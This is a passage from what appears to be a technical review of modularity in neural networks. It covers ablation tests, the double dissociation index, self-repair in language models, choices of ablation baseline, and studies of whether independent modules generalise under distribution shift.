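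If the faithfulness of explanations varies between training runs, choosing the best of up to 18 settings could find a better model even if the penalty had no effect. The final test used separate data, which guards against results that were good only on the validation examples, but not against the advantage of having more models to choose from. A fairer comparison would train 18 sets of models without a penalty and choose among them by the same rule.

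Even if the improvement is real, it might not come from greater independence between the experts. A penalty strong enough to change their representations may also change which features the model relies on, and some features are easier for an explanation to identify than others.

### Causes of redundancy and comparisons before and after a shift

If two experts still have a high similarity score after checks for sample size and shared means, they are redundant on the inputs used. The score does not identify the cause. Experts in one layer all receive the same representation of a token, so a strong pattern in it can make them respond alike. Inherited weights, similar training data and a shared correct answer can have the same effect, as with Gendron and colleagues' modules. The score also does not show whether the model needs both experts, because two similar outputs may differ in a small component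 that a later layer depends on.

These studies offer even less evidence on whether redundancy rises under distribution shift, because most measured experts on only one kind of data.

| Study | Inputs used to compare experts | Same experts compared on familiar and shifted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Tangtartharakul and Storrs | STL10 and THINGS photographs | Yes, by how well each expert separates categories |
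| Nguyen and colleagues | Unseen styles in OfficeHome, familiar styles in PACS | No |
| He and colleagues | One fixed set of tokens | No |
| Yan and colleagues | One common set of images per dataset | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Test examples from the datasets used in training | No |

The PACS and OfficeHome results cannot replace a comparison before and after a shift, because they come from different models trained on different images. In Yan and colleagues' work, each expert learned from a different part of the stream, so the images are a mix of familiar and unfamiliar ones for any one expert. Splitting the images by when they appeared would separate the familiar ones from the unfamiliar.

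Nguyen and colleagues could make the missing measurement for GMoE without new training. They trained each network on three OfficeHome styles, so they could compute the same cosine similarity on held-out pictures in those styles. If it were also about 0.92, the shift would not explain the similarity on unseen styles.

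## Ablation experiments that test functional independence directly

Correlations don't show which parts of a network depend on which, so researchers also have to intervene in it.

Suppose the shape and colour modules have a correlation of 0.8 on a new set of pictures. A researcher can disable the colour module by fixing its output at a constant value. If the network still names shapes as well as before, shape naming doesn't need the colour module on these pictures, despite the correlation.

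The researcher can also leave the colour module running but give it a different picture. If the modules are functionally independent, the network should name the shape in the first picture and the colour in the second.

Neither intervention detects leakage that enters a module directly from the picture, so the researcher also has to vary the colours themselves.

### The double dissociation index

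Ablating only one module can give misleading results. Suppose disabling the shape module lowers accuracy on shapes from 95 to 60 per cent but leaves accuracy on colours at 95 per cent. The module may specialise in shape, or naming colours may be so easy that the network can do it after almost any damage. Disabling the colour module instead helps to distinguish these explanations. If only colour naming suffers, the two results together form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty can't explain.

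Saha and colleagues measure the strength of a double dissociation with an index:

DDI = max( min(d₁, d₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 ).

Disabling the part for task 1 lowers accuracy on task 1 by d₁, and disabling the part for task 2 lowers it by c₁. d₂ and c₂ are the corresponding drops on task 2. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops (d₁ and d₂) minus the larger of the two unintended ones (c₁ and c₂), or zero if the result is negative.

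In one of their tasks, a recurrent network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, plus a signal indicating which to report. The results below are averages over ten networks.

| Part disabled | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

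The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 2.6 and 3.6 points. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

An index of 1 would require accuracy to fall from 100 per cent to zero, which is unlikely here because a network guessing between two possible answers would still be right half of the time. The largest drop to expect is therefore 37.2 points, and an index of 0.278 is about three quarters of that maximum. Indices from tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable.

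The last row shows that the separation is incomplete. Disabling everything outside the two subspaces lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the rest of the network contains information that both tasks use or that duplicates what is in the subspaces.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

The networks in these experiments have 256 neurons, whose activations at one time step form a vector h. Saha and colleagues look for a matrix Q that converts h into new coordinates, z = Qh. They assign one block of coordinates to task A and another to task B, and leave the rest unassigned. To disable a block, they set its coordinates to zero at every time step, convert the vector back with Q⁻¹, and let the network continue.

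They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

- At the level of neurons, Q can only reorder them, so each block is a group of neurons.
- At the level of rotations, Q can mix neurons but must preserve all lengths and angles.
- At the level of linear maps, Q can also stretch and shear the space, within a limit. It can then separate directions that are not at right angles, which a rotation cannot do.

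The levels are nested, because reordering is a special case of rotation (if reflections count as rotations) and rotation is a special case of a linear map. Any separation that exists at a stricter level also exists at a looser one.

To learn Q, the researchers record hidden states while the network performs both tasks. They train Q together with two linear readouts, one that must produce the correct outputs for task A from block A alone, and one that must do the same for task B from block B. This objective requires each block to be sufficient for its task, but it does not require the network to depend on that block or prevent the block from containing information about the other task. The ablation therefore tests something that the objective does not guarantee.

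The main comparison used networks trained on 11 tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues trained networks with two activation functions, softplus and tanh, which convert a neuron's total input into its output. Softplus never goes below zero and has no upper limit, while tanh levels off at −1 and 1.

| How the parts were chosen | Softplus network | Tanh network |
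|---|---|---|
| Neurons, by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Even a learned assignment of neurons to tasks raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. The contrast with softplus fits the analysis by Dorrell and colleagues, in which requiring activations to be nonnegative helps single neurons specialise.

The neurons' activity alone would have been a poor guide to their specialisation. In the tanh network, 30 per cent of the neurons varied more than three times as much during one task as during the other, but disabling neurons chosen in this way damaged the wrong task so much that the index was zero.

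In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation, although every rotation is a linear map. The search evidently does not always find the best map, so a low index does not prove that no separation exists at that level.

The motion-and-colour networks show even more clearly that a network can contain information it does not need. For each attribute, the researchers found the single direction in the hidden state that best predicted it. These directions accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in motion and 76 per cent in colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Only removing larger subspaces, found with a linear map, produced a double dissociation. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave an index near zero.

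### Could the method create the modules it finds?

A flexible enough map might separate any two tasks, whether or not the network does. Saha and colleagues first tested for this by applying the method to pairs of tasks that share computations, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing them after a delay. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.052 for these pairs, compared with 0.70 and 0.47 for the pair that shares no computations.

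One control replaced each learned map in the ten motion-and-colour networks with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010. These results are strong evidence that the flexibility of a linear map is not enough to produce the dissociation.

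The researchers measured the final accuracies on 500 held-out trials per task. During training, they repeatedly checked the sum of the intended drops in accuracy and kept the version of Q with the highest sum. The held-out trials protect against a map that works only on the trials used to choose it. But they came from the same tasks as the training trials, so the experiment did not test whether the dissociation survives a distribution shift.

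The abstract also states that content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, dissociate under subspace ablation. The experiments on those models tested whether an image's or sentence's nearest neighbours in a subspace shared the relevant property, without disabling anything. In one vision model, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share an image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. This is good evidence of statistical separation, but it doesn't establish that the model could recognise objects without the style subspace. Saha and colleagues describe a behavioural test of this kind as a natural next step.

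One of these retrieval tests did use unusual inputs, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The content subspace still grouped the images by outline. But both subspaces retrieved images with matching textures well, which the researchers attribute partly to the broad texture categories. The test therefore doesn't show how much texture leaks into the content subspace on such images.

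### Modules in networks that navigate

Saha and colleagues chose the tasks first and then searched for a subspace for each. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) instead found modules without first specifying their functions, then disabled the modules to find out what they did.

The networks controlled an agent that moved through a small grid towards a key or a goal. During training, each neuron had a position, and the penalty on each weight increased with the distance between the two neurons it connected. The training procedure also moved important neurons closer to the neurons they were connected to. Stronger penalties produced networks with more separate groups of neurons.

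To find the groups, the researchers applied a standard clustering algorithm to the weights and, separately, to the Pearson correlations between the neurons' activations. They then merged neighbouring groups in the weight-based clustering whenever this raised the sum of two scores. The first score, isolation, is the average share of a group's connection strength that stays inside the group. The second measures agreement between the two clusterings and is about 0 for unrelated clusterings and 1 for identical ones.

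The agreement rose from 0.24 under the weakest penalty to 0.83 under one of the strongest. Correlations therefore indicated the wiring fairly well in strongly penalised networks but poorly in weakly penalised ones.

Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing all its parameters with −50. The table shows the results over 10,000 episodes for two networks that had to reach the correct key out of two.

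| Penalty | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Strong | Up/down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Strong | Left/right | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| Weak | None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Weak | Up/down | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Weak | Left/right | 72% | 28% | 16% |

In the strongly penalised network, each ablation nearly eliminated movement along one axis. The separation was weaker in the other network, where the agent still moved left or right in 28 per cent of its actions after losing the module for that axis.

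This pattern resembles a double dissociation but doesn't establish one, because the percentages of moves have to add up to 100. If the agent stops moving up and down, its share of left and right moves must rise, even if it no longer chooses correctly between them. A better test would count correct choices in episodes where the key is in the agent's row.

Soligo and colleagues argue that the remaining modules keep their decision-making ability, because the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. In the three-dimensional version, disabling the forward/backward module lowered that share from about 9 per cent to about 2. But episodes also grew from fewer than three actions to about 25, and the share of episodes that ended in failure rose from 23 to 60 per cent. Poor decisions by the remaining modules and the longer time the agent spent among obstacles could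 both explain that rise, and these figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

The researchers also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In the same task, success fell from 77 per cent to between 9 and 39 per cent, whereas disabling a module reduced it to between 40 and 53 per cent. An agent with a reversed module acts on wrong information rather than just losing an ability. Functional independence therefore doesn't protect a system from a module that produces wrong outputs.

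### Neurons that respond alike and neurons that act alike

Correlation compares how neurons respond to inputs, whereas ablation measures how they affect outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether these two approaches identify the same modules.

They measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in several ways. One was the absolute covariance of the neurons' activations, |cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|, which depends on what comes before the neurons. Another depends on what comes after them:

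S(i, j) = | average over inputs of Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂hⱼ) |.

The derivative ∂yₖ/∂hᵢ is how much output k changes when neuron i's activation rises slightly. If two neurons always have the same activation, but one raises only the score for the digit 3 and the other raises only the score for the digit 8, their correlation is 1 and S is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained over 300 networks to recognise handwritten digits and clustered the neurons by each measure. Clusterings based on responses tended to agree with one another, as did those based on effects, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. The result held in wider and deeper networks. Training brought the two kinds slightly closer together.

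The researchers caution that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution, and that responses and effects may match better in larger networks with more structured tasks. Their measures of effect also use derivatives, which describe small changes and may not predict the effect of disabling a neuron entirely. The study still gives clear reason not to treat a cluster of correlated neurons as a functional module.

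They also found that dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, unexpectedly produced groups of neurons that behaved like near-copies of one another. This raised clustering scores, although the network had not divided its work in any ordinary sense.

### Backups that hide a module's role

Near-copies are a problem for ablation too. Suppose two modules can each recognise shapes without the other. Disabling either one leaves accuracy at 95 per cent, so neither seems to matter, but disabling both reduces accuracy to chance.

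Language models compensate for damage even when trained without dropout. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, a later layer often changed its output to partly compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to single attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) and to text from across the models' training data. The compensation was imperfect and varied between heads.

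A backup can distort the double dissociation index in either direction. It can make a specialised module look unimportant by hiding an intended drop. It can also hide an unintended drop, so that two modules look more independent than they are. For example, if the shape module normally uses a signal from the colour module but has a substitute, disabling the colour module has no effect on shape naming. Researchers can search for backups by disabling the main part and then measuring whether other parts have become more important, an approach mentioned in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

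### What to put in place of the disabled activations

An ablation has to replace a module's activations with something, and the choice can change the result. The main options are:

- **Zero ablation** uses zero. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is normally between 8 and 12, zero is a signal that the rest of the network has never received.
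- **Mean ablation** uses the average activation over a reference set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses the activation from a different input.
- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance.

Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its usual activity. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods remove only information that varies across the reference inputs. If every reference picture has a black background, mean ablation doesn't remove the module's response to black backgrounds.

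*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting activations to zero in image networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

The choice of ablation method matters most when the apparent specialisation is small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits, the connections that a model seems to use for a task, from different ranges of inputs. Under resample ablation, the circuits had a small advantage on the inputs they came from. This advantage was not statistically significant under mean ablation and disappeared under zero ablation, which reduced the larger models' accuracy to below 0.4 per cent.

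*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more robust result for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model. The researchers selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to each domain of tasks. Disabling a domain's neurons reduced performance in that domain more than disabling other domains' neurons did. It also reduced performance in that domain more than in the others. Both results held in every domain and under all three types of ablation they tried.

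### Repeating an ablation on shifted inputs

Ablations on familiar data can mislead about what a network needs on new data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested this by making attention uniform across tokens. This reduced accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had substantial effects on out-of-distribution data. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The paper suggests that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

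A researcher can test whether two modules stay functionally independent by running the same pair of ablations on familiar and shifted inputs. The modules, including any learned map Q, have to stay fixed, because relearning Q on the new data would show whether some separation exists there, not whether the original one still holds.

The index also needs a correction for overall accuracy. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and disabling a module always removes 80 per cent of the network's above-chance accuracy on the module's own task and 10 per cent on the other.

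| | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation, both tasks | 90% | 60% |
| Drop on the module's own task | 32 points | 8 points |
| Drop on the other task | 4 points | 1 point |
| Double dissociation index | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Index divided by above-chance accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The raw index falls by three quarters, although the modules are just as independent as before. Dividing by above-chance accuracy removes the false decline. If accuracy on the shifted inputs is close to chance, no correction will help, because ablation can barely lower accuracy any further.

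Mean ablation also requires choosing whether to take the mean from the familiar or the shifted inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that a mean from the wrong kind of input adds an unnatural disturbance of its own. The study compared each ablation of a block in an image network with random damage of the same size. Under Gaussian noise, disabling some early blocks reduced performance by up to 4.1 percentage points more than random damage did. Under blur and JPEG compression, random damage did more harm in most of the comparisons that showed a significant difference. The means came from clean images, so the study's warning applies to these results. A researcher could run the ablation with both means and trust only the conclusions that hold for both.

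A shift in the data can also change the result of an ablation while leaving a correlation intact. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a language model feature that detects the role of a particular name in a sentence. After the prompts were reworded, the feature still distinguished the two kinds of sentence perfectly, but removing it had less effect on the model's answers. A monitor based on the feature would have worked as well as before, but using the feature to change the model's behaviour would have been less reliable.

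None of these tests under shift, and apparently no other published study, disabled each of two specialised modules in turn and measured both tasks on familiar and new inputs. It is therefore still unknown how often a double dissociation found on familiar data disappears on shifted data.

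## Studies of whether independent modules generalise better

Much of the interest in independent modules comes from the hope that a network whose modules stay independent will make fewer mistakes on new data. The argument for this has four premises.

1. Separate mechanisms produce the data, and a shift usually changes only a few of them.
2. Training gives each mechanism a module of its own.
3. Each module still follows its mechanism on inputs unlike those in training.
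4. The rest of the network still selects the right modules and combines their outputs correctly.

If all four are true, the shape module stays valid when the colours of objects change, so engineers would have to retrain only the colour module. The network should also handle new combinations of shape and colour. Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 kinds of object, but separate modules could handle all 100 after training on a fraction of them, provided that the training objects include every shape and every colour and do not tie particular shapes to particular colours. *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms* (2021) treats a module's ability to keep working despite unrelated changes as the special focus of research on independent mechanisms.

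Each premise can fail. Dim light changes both the outlines and the colours in a picture, so it may disrupt every module at once. Mittal and colleagues found that training often doesn't give each mechanism its own module, even when there are as many modules as rules. A module can also follow its mechanism throughout the training range but not outside it, like the colour module that responded to elongation only when it was extreme. And a network can combine good modules badly. On some puzzles, Gendron and colleagues' full system was less accurate than either of two modules alone.

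Research on this argument addresses three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The design claim: building a network from separate modules improves its accuracy on new data.
- The prediction claim: a measurement of how independent the modules are predicts that accuracy.
- The causal claim: networks fail on new data because their modules lose independence.

The design claim could be true even if the other two are false, since a modular network might generalise better only because it has fewer weights to fit.

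### Modules that compete for input

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues tested the design claim. An ordinary recurrent network can connect every neuron to every other from one time step to the next. To keep six unrelated processes apart, training would have to set five sixths of those connections to exactly zero. Goyal and colleagues instead divided the network into modules with separate weights and made the modules compete for the input. Each time step has four stages:

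1. Every module compares its current state with each element of the input and with an extra, empty element made of zeros, and divides its attention among them.
2. The modules that give the empty element the least attention win. The researchers fix the number of winners in advance.
3. The winners read the input and update their states, each with its own weights. The other modules keep their states unchanged.
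4. The winners read from the states of all the modules and add the result to their own.

The attention in the first stage is

softmax( (hW_q)(XW_e)ᵀ / √d ),

where h is the module's state, X lists the input elements, W_q and W_e are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors that the module compares. Suppose three modules give the empty element 20, 60 and 90 per cent of their attention, and two can win. The first two update their states, and the third waits.

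In one test, a network had to read a short string of characters, wait through a series of blank steps and then reproduce the string. After training with 50 blank steps, the modular network had a loss of 0.00 when tested with 200. An LSTM (a standard recurrent network) of the same size had a loss of 3.56, and a transformer had 0.54. Different modules were active during the string and during the blanks, which fits the argument. But inactive modules also keep their states, so they can carry the string through any number of blank steps. This protected memory is a simpler explanation, and it may be enough for the task whether or not the modules capture separate mechanisms.

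In another test, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They trained on 14-by-14-pixel images and then classified larger ones. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly, averaged over three trials.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
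| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM, 600 neurons | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, the network had a large lead over the LSTM on the bigger images, but with five it lost that lead and did worse than with all six. Competition therefore helped only at some settings, and with three trials per setting it's hard to know how much of this pattern is noise.

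Other tests changed the contents of a scene. Networks trained on videos of four bouncing balls had to predict the motion of six to eight, and networks trained on six to eight had to predict the motion of four. The modular network predicted better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM from 256 to 512 neurons barely changed the gap. In a game where an agent had to fetch a particular object, the modular network performed perfectly when the distracting objects were familiar. It did less well with new ones, but still far better than the LSTM.

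These modules exchanged information in the last stage, and when Goyal and colleagues removed that exchange, results on the string and digit tasks got worse. They did not report how strongly the modules' activations were correlated, so the experiments support the design claim but do not test the other two.

Several later papers extend the design. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) arranges the modules in layers that exchange information in both directions. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) keeps the competition and communication but changes how the parts learn. Goyal co-authored both. *RigLSTM* (2023) builds competing modules into another type of recurrent unit. None of these papers was designed to replicate the original tests, and independent replications are hard to find. Mittal and colleagues got poor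 regression results with recurrent modules, which is discouraging but only a partial check because those modules did not compete for input.

### How many examples a modular network needs

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined the design claim mathematically in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. They asked how many training examples a network needs as m, the number of independent ways its inputs vary, increases.

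To make the problem solvable, they treat a network's output as a linear function of its p adjustable parameters, with random Gaussian features as coefficients. The true function has infinitely many parameters, of which the network controls only the first p. They assume that, even with unlimited data, this leaves a share of the true function's variance unexplained equal to

(p + 1)^(−1/Ωᵐ),

where Ω is a constant greater than 1. If Ω is 2, reducing this share to a tenth takes about 100 parameters when m is 1, 10,000 when m is 2 and 100 million when m is 3. A network with one output also needs at least as many examples as parameters to determine them all. Boopathy and colleagues describe the growth in examples as exponential. Their formula makes it steeper still, though with Ω close to 1 the two are hard to tell apart over a few dimensions.

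They then consider a task that is a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on only b directions in the input. The modular network has the same form:

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) Σ ŷⱼ(Ûⱼᵀx).

Each of the K modules, ŷⱼ, receives only the b numbers that the matrix Ûⱼ extracts from the input. The unexplained share is now (p + 1)^(−1/Ωᵇ), which does not depend on m. With b = 1 and Ω = 2, about 100 parameters are enough for the module functions, regardless of how many dimensions the input has.

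Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples needed is independent of m. However, the network also has to learn which directions matter, which adds mb unknowns in their linear model, and such a model can't determine more unknowns than it has training outputs. By that count, the number of examples still grows in proportion to m. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it holds only if the task is a sum of simple functions and the modules have the matching form.

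In practice, the modules also have to find the right directions. On a task built from sums of sine waves, an ordinary modular network that started from random weights needed more examples than an undivided one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore devised a way to choose the directions before normal training starts. For each candidate set, they calculate the size of the smallest weights that would fit the training data exactly,

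yᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the training outputs and K here is a matrix of similarities between inputs as the modules receive them. They then adjust the directions to make this number smaller. Suppose the correct output depends only on elongation. Two pictures with almost the same redness may then need very different outputs, so a module that receives only redness needs enormous weights to fit both. A module that receives elongation does not.

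With this preparation, the modular network needed the fewest examples on the sine-wave task, and its directions were close to the true ones. It was also the most accurate at naming the class of every photograph in inputs that joined several CIFAR-10 photographs together, and it could classify combinations of classes absent from training. In practice, though, the preparation did not remove the dependence on m.

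A third task used modules that respond to distance from a point instead of position along a direction. The average test loss over five trials was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the modular network with the preparation. The standard errors of the last two are 0.14 and 0.10, so the difference between the two modular networks could be due to chance, but their advantage over the undivided network is clearer.

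These results support a narrower version of the design claim, which is that modules help if they match the structure of the task. They provide little evidence about the prediction claim, because the measurement compared each module with the true direction rather than comparing the modules' activations with one another.

### Modules that undo image corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested whether networks can recombine what they have learned. They corrupted photographs and handwritten characters in six ways: changing the contrast, blurring, adding noise, inverting the colours, rotating by 90 degrees and swirling. They trained the networks on clean images and on images with one corruption each, then tested them on 160 unseen combinations of two to six corruptions.

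The researchers compared three approaches. The first was ordinary training on all the images together. The second added a penalty to encourage invariance, meaning that a picture should have the same representation whichever corruption it has undergone. For the third, modular approach, they trained a network on clean images, froze it, and then trained one small module for each corruption. Each module sits between two layers and converts the representation of a corrupted image into that of the clean original. For a blurred and inverted image, the network applies the blur and inversion modules in sequence.

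All three approaches did well on single corruptions. On combinations, the modular approach had the highest average accuracy in every comparison across three datasets except pairs of corruptions on photographs of faces, where training for invariance was slightly better. With five or six corruptions, the two non-modular approaches rarely did better than guessing.

The comparison favours the modular network, because the researchers gave it, but not the other networks, information about which corruptions each test image contained. The modular results also varied more between random starts, mainly because the procedure for choosing where to insert each module didn't always find the best place. Mason and colleagues trained with three random starts per dataset and based their main figures on the one they considered most instructive. With another start, the modules did substantially worse on faces.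 The study is good evidence that correctly chosen modules can be recombined, but weaker evidence that a modular network would outperform the others if it had to choose its own modules.

Mason and colleagues also measured invariance in each network's second-to-last layer. One score was high if a neuron responded similarly to all the single corruptions. On handwritten characters, this score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations. Some modular networks had low invariance but were more accurate than the other two approaches were on any combination. Another score compared a neuron's response to a combination with its response to the most similar of the single corruptions in it. That score correlated strongly with accuracy, but computing it requires activations on the new data. Invariance on familiar corruptions mostly did not carry over to combinations. Results on the other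 datasets were broadly similar, except that invariance did predict accuracy for ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

Invariance to corruption concerns how one neuron responds to different versions of an image, not whether modules are independent, so the finding bears on the prediction claim only by analogy. It is still a reason for caution, because a property that sounds useful for generalisation can hold on familiar data without predicting performance on new data.

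### Modularity and error when inputs depend on one another

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) tested the prediction claim more directly, using small networks. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, they trained 300 networks at a time on data with three separate groups of five inputs, where each group determined its own group of outputs. They then looked for groups of neurons in the trained weights. For every pair of neurons, they counted how many other neurons both connected to, and calculated a modularity score from these counts. The score is high if most of the shared connections lie within groups.

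When the input groups were unrelated, networks with higher modularity tended to have lower test error. The correlation was −0.58 under the main comparison's settings, so modularity accounted for about a third of the variation in error. There was no such link in one of the nine combinations of settings tested.

Watanabe and colleagues then made the groups dependent. If z₁ and z₆ are unrelated random numbers, the first input of the first group is z₁ and the first input of the second group is

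(1 − α)z₆ + αz₁.

They treated the other inputs and the third group the same way. The correlation between two such inputs is α / √((1 − α)² + α²), which gives the middle column of the table.

| α | Correlation between matching inputs | Correlation between modularity and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
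| 0.7 | 0.92 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The link between modularity and error was as strong when matching inputs had a correlation of 0.71 as when they were unrelated. It disappeared only when they were nearly identical. On real statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation between modularity and error was −0.03.

The decline occurs because a network can use either of two nearly identical inputs and still get the right answer. Connections between the groups then do no harm, so a network can be accurate without being modular. But the test data had the same dependence between inputs as the training data. If the two inputs differed more in new data, a network that had used the wrong one would make mistakes, and modularity might again predict which networks do well. Watanabe and colleagues did not test this, so their results concern structural modularity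 and accuracy on data like the training data.

### Why coupled blocks are a different case

In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found that large language models whose transformer blocks (the layers that a token's representation passes through one after another) were more closely coupled scored higher on standard tests. This seems to contradict the argument that independent modules generalise better.

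Each block adds an update to the representation it receives:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + fₗ(xₗ₋₁).

The Jacobian Jₗ is a matrix that describes how the update changes when the input changes slightly. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, writes it as USVᵀ. V contains the input directions to which the block responds most strongly, U contains the directions of the resulting changes, and S holds the strength of each response. To compare this block with another, Aubry and colleagues take the other block's leading directions, U′ and V′, and compute

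A = U′ᵀ Jₗ V′,

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + s₂ + …),

where ‖A − S‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences and the s are the strengths in S. Suppose a block stretches two perpendicular directions by factors of 2 and 1. Its coupling is 1 with any block that stretches the same directions in the same order of strength, and 0.67 with one whose directions lie at 45 degrees to them.

Across more than 30 openly available models, average coupling accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in test scores, more than the number of parameters or blocks did. The figure was 93 per cent for three image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured repeatedly during training. Coupling and accuracy both rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. None of these tests involved a deliberate shift in the data.

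Coupling between blocks is also a different thing from correlation between parallel modules. The shape module and the colour module both receive the picture, whereas a block receives whatever the previous blocks have produced, so altering an early block alters the input of every later one. If each Jacobian is a good approximation of its block, the whole model is roughly a product:

x_L = (I + J_L) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) x₀.

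When the blocks share their leading directions, their effects compound. Thirty blocks that each stretch the same direction by 10 per cent multiply it by about 17, but if each block stretches a different direction, each direction grows by only 10 per cent. Strong coupling may therefore be a sign that successive steps of one computation work together. Blocks in sequence can do separate jobs, as Mason and colleagues' corruption modules do, but each still depends on the ones before it.

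The study also measures something different: the similarity between blocks' Jacobians, which describe how each block's output responds to small changes in its input, rather than the correlation between their activations. The result is a reason not to assume that less coupling is always better, but it isn't evidence against the prediction claim for modules that run side by side.

### Familiar functions in unfamiliar positions

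Tests of recombination can also mislead because of how researchers choose the training and test data. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to apply a named sequence of functions to a string of letters. One sequence might be "sort the letters, then keep only the vowels". They trained the models on some sequences and tested them on others. The parts being recombined were functions in the task, and the researchers didn't look for corresponding modules inside the networks.

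A new sequence of functions can be equivalent to one in the training set. For example, keeping the vowels and then sorting gives the same result as sorting and then keeping the vowels, so a model that has learned one order has also learned the answers for the other. Pruthi and colleagues divided the sequences so that none in the test set was even partially equivalent to one in training. Small models that produced only the final answer were then 4 per cent accurate, compared with 70 per cent when every test sequence had an equivalent in training. With functions that had no equivalent combinations, these models scored zero at every length from two to six functions. Models that wrote out each intermediate result stayed close to perfect when the training and test sequences had the same length.

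Even those models failed when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions. Pruthi and colleagues measured this shift by comparing how often each function f occupies each position i of the k positions in the sequence:

D = (1/k) Σᵢ Σ_f P_test(f, i) ln [ P_test(f, i) / P_train(f, i) ].

If every function is equally common in every position in both sets, D is 0. Suppose there are two functions, and sorting comes first in 90 per cent of training sequences but in 10 per cent of test sequences. The first position then contributes 1.76 to the inner sum. As D rose, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model, even though they had been trained on every function.

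Most of these results come from small transformers trained from scratch. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, a 2024 language model, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs with the same function as the test programs, but only slightly otherwise. The researchers could not control the positions of components in real programs, so this experiment supports only the point about equivalence.

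The study is relevant to whether a network that has learned the parts can recombine them. High accuracy on new combinations may come from equivalent combinations in training, and low accuracy may come from an unfamiliar position, even if the network's modules are as independent as before. Mason and colleagues' test involved an extreme shift in position. The blur module trained only on images whose sole corruption was blur, but in a combination it could receive an image that still contained noise or a swirl. That could explain some of the errors without any change in how the modules relate to one another.

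### Evidence on the causal claim

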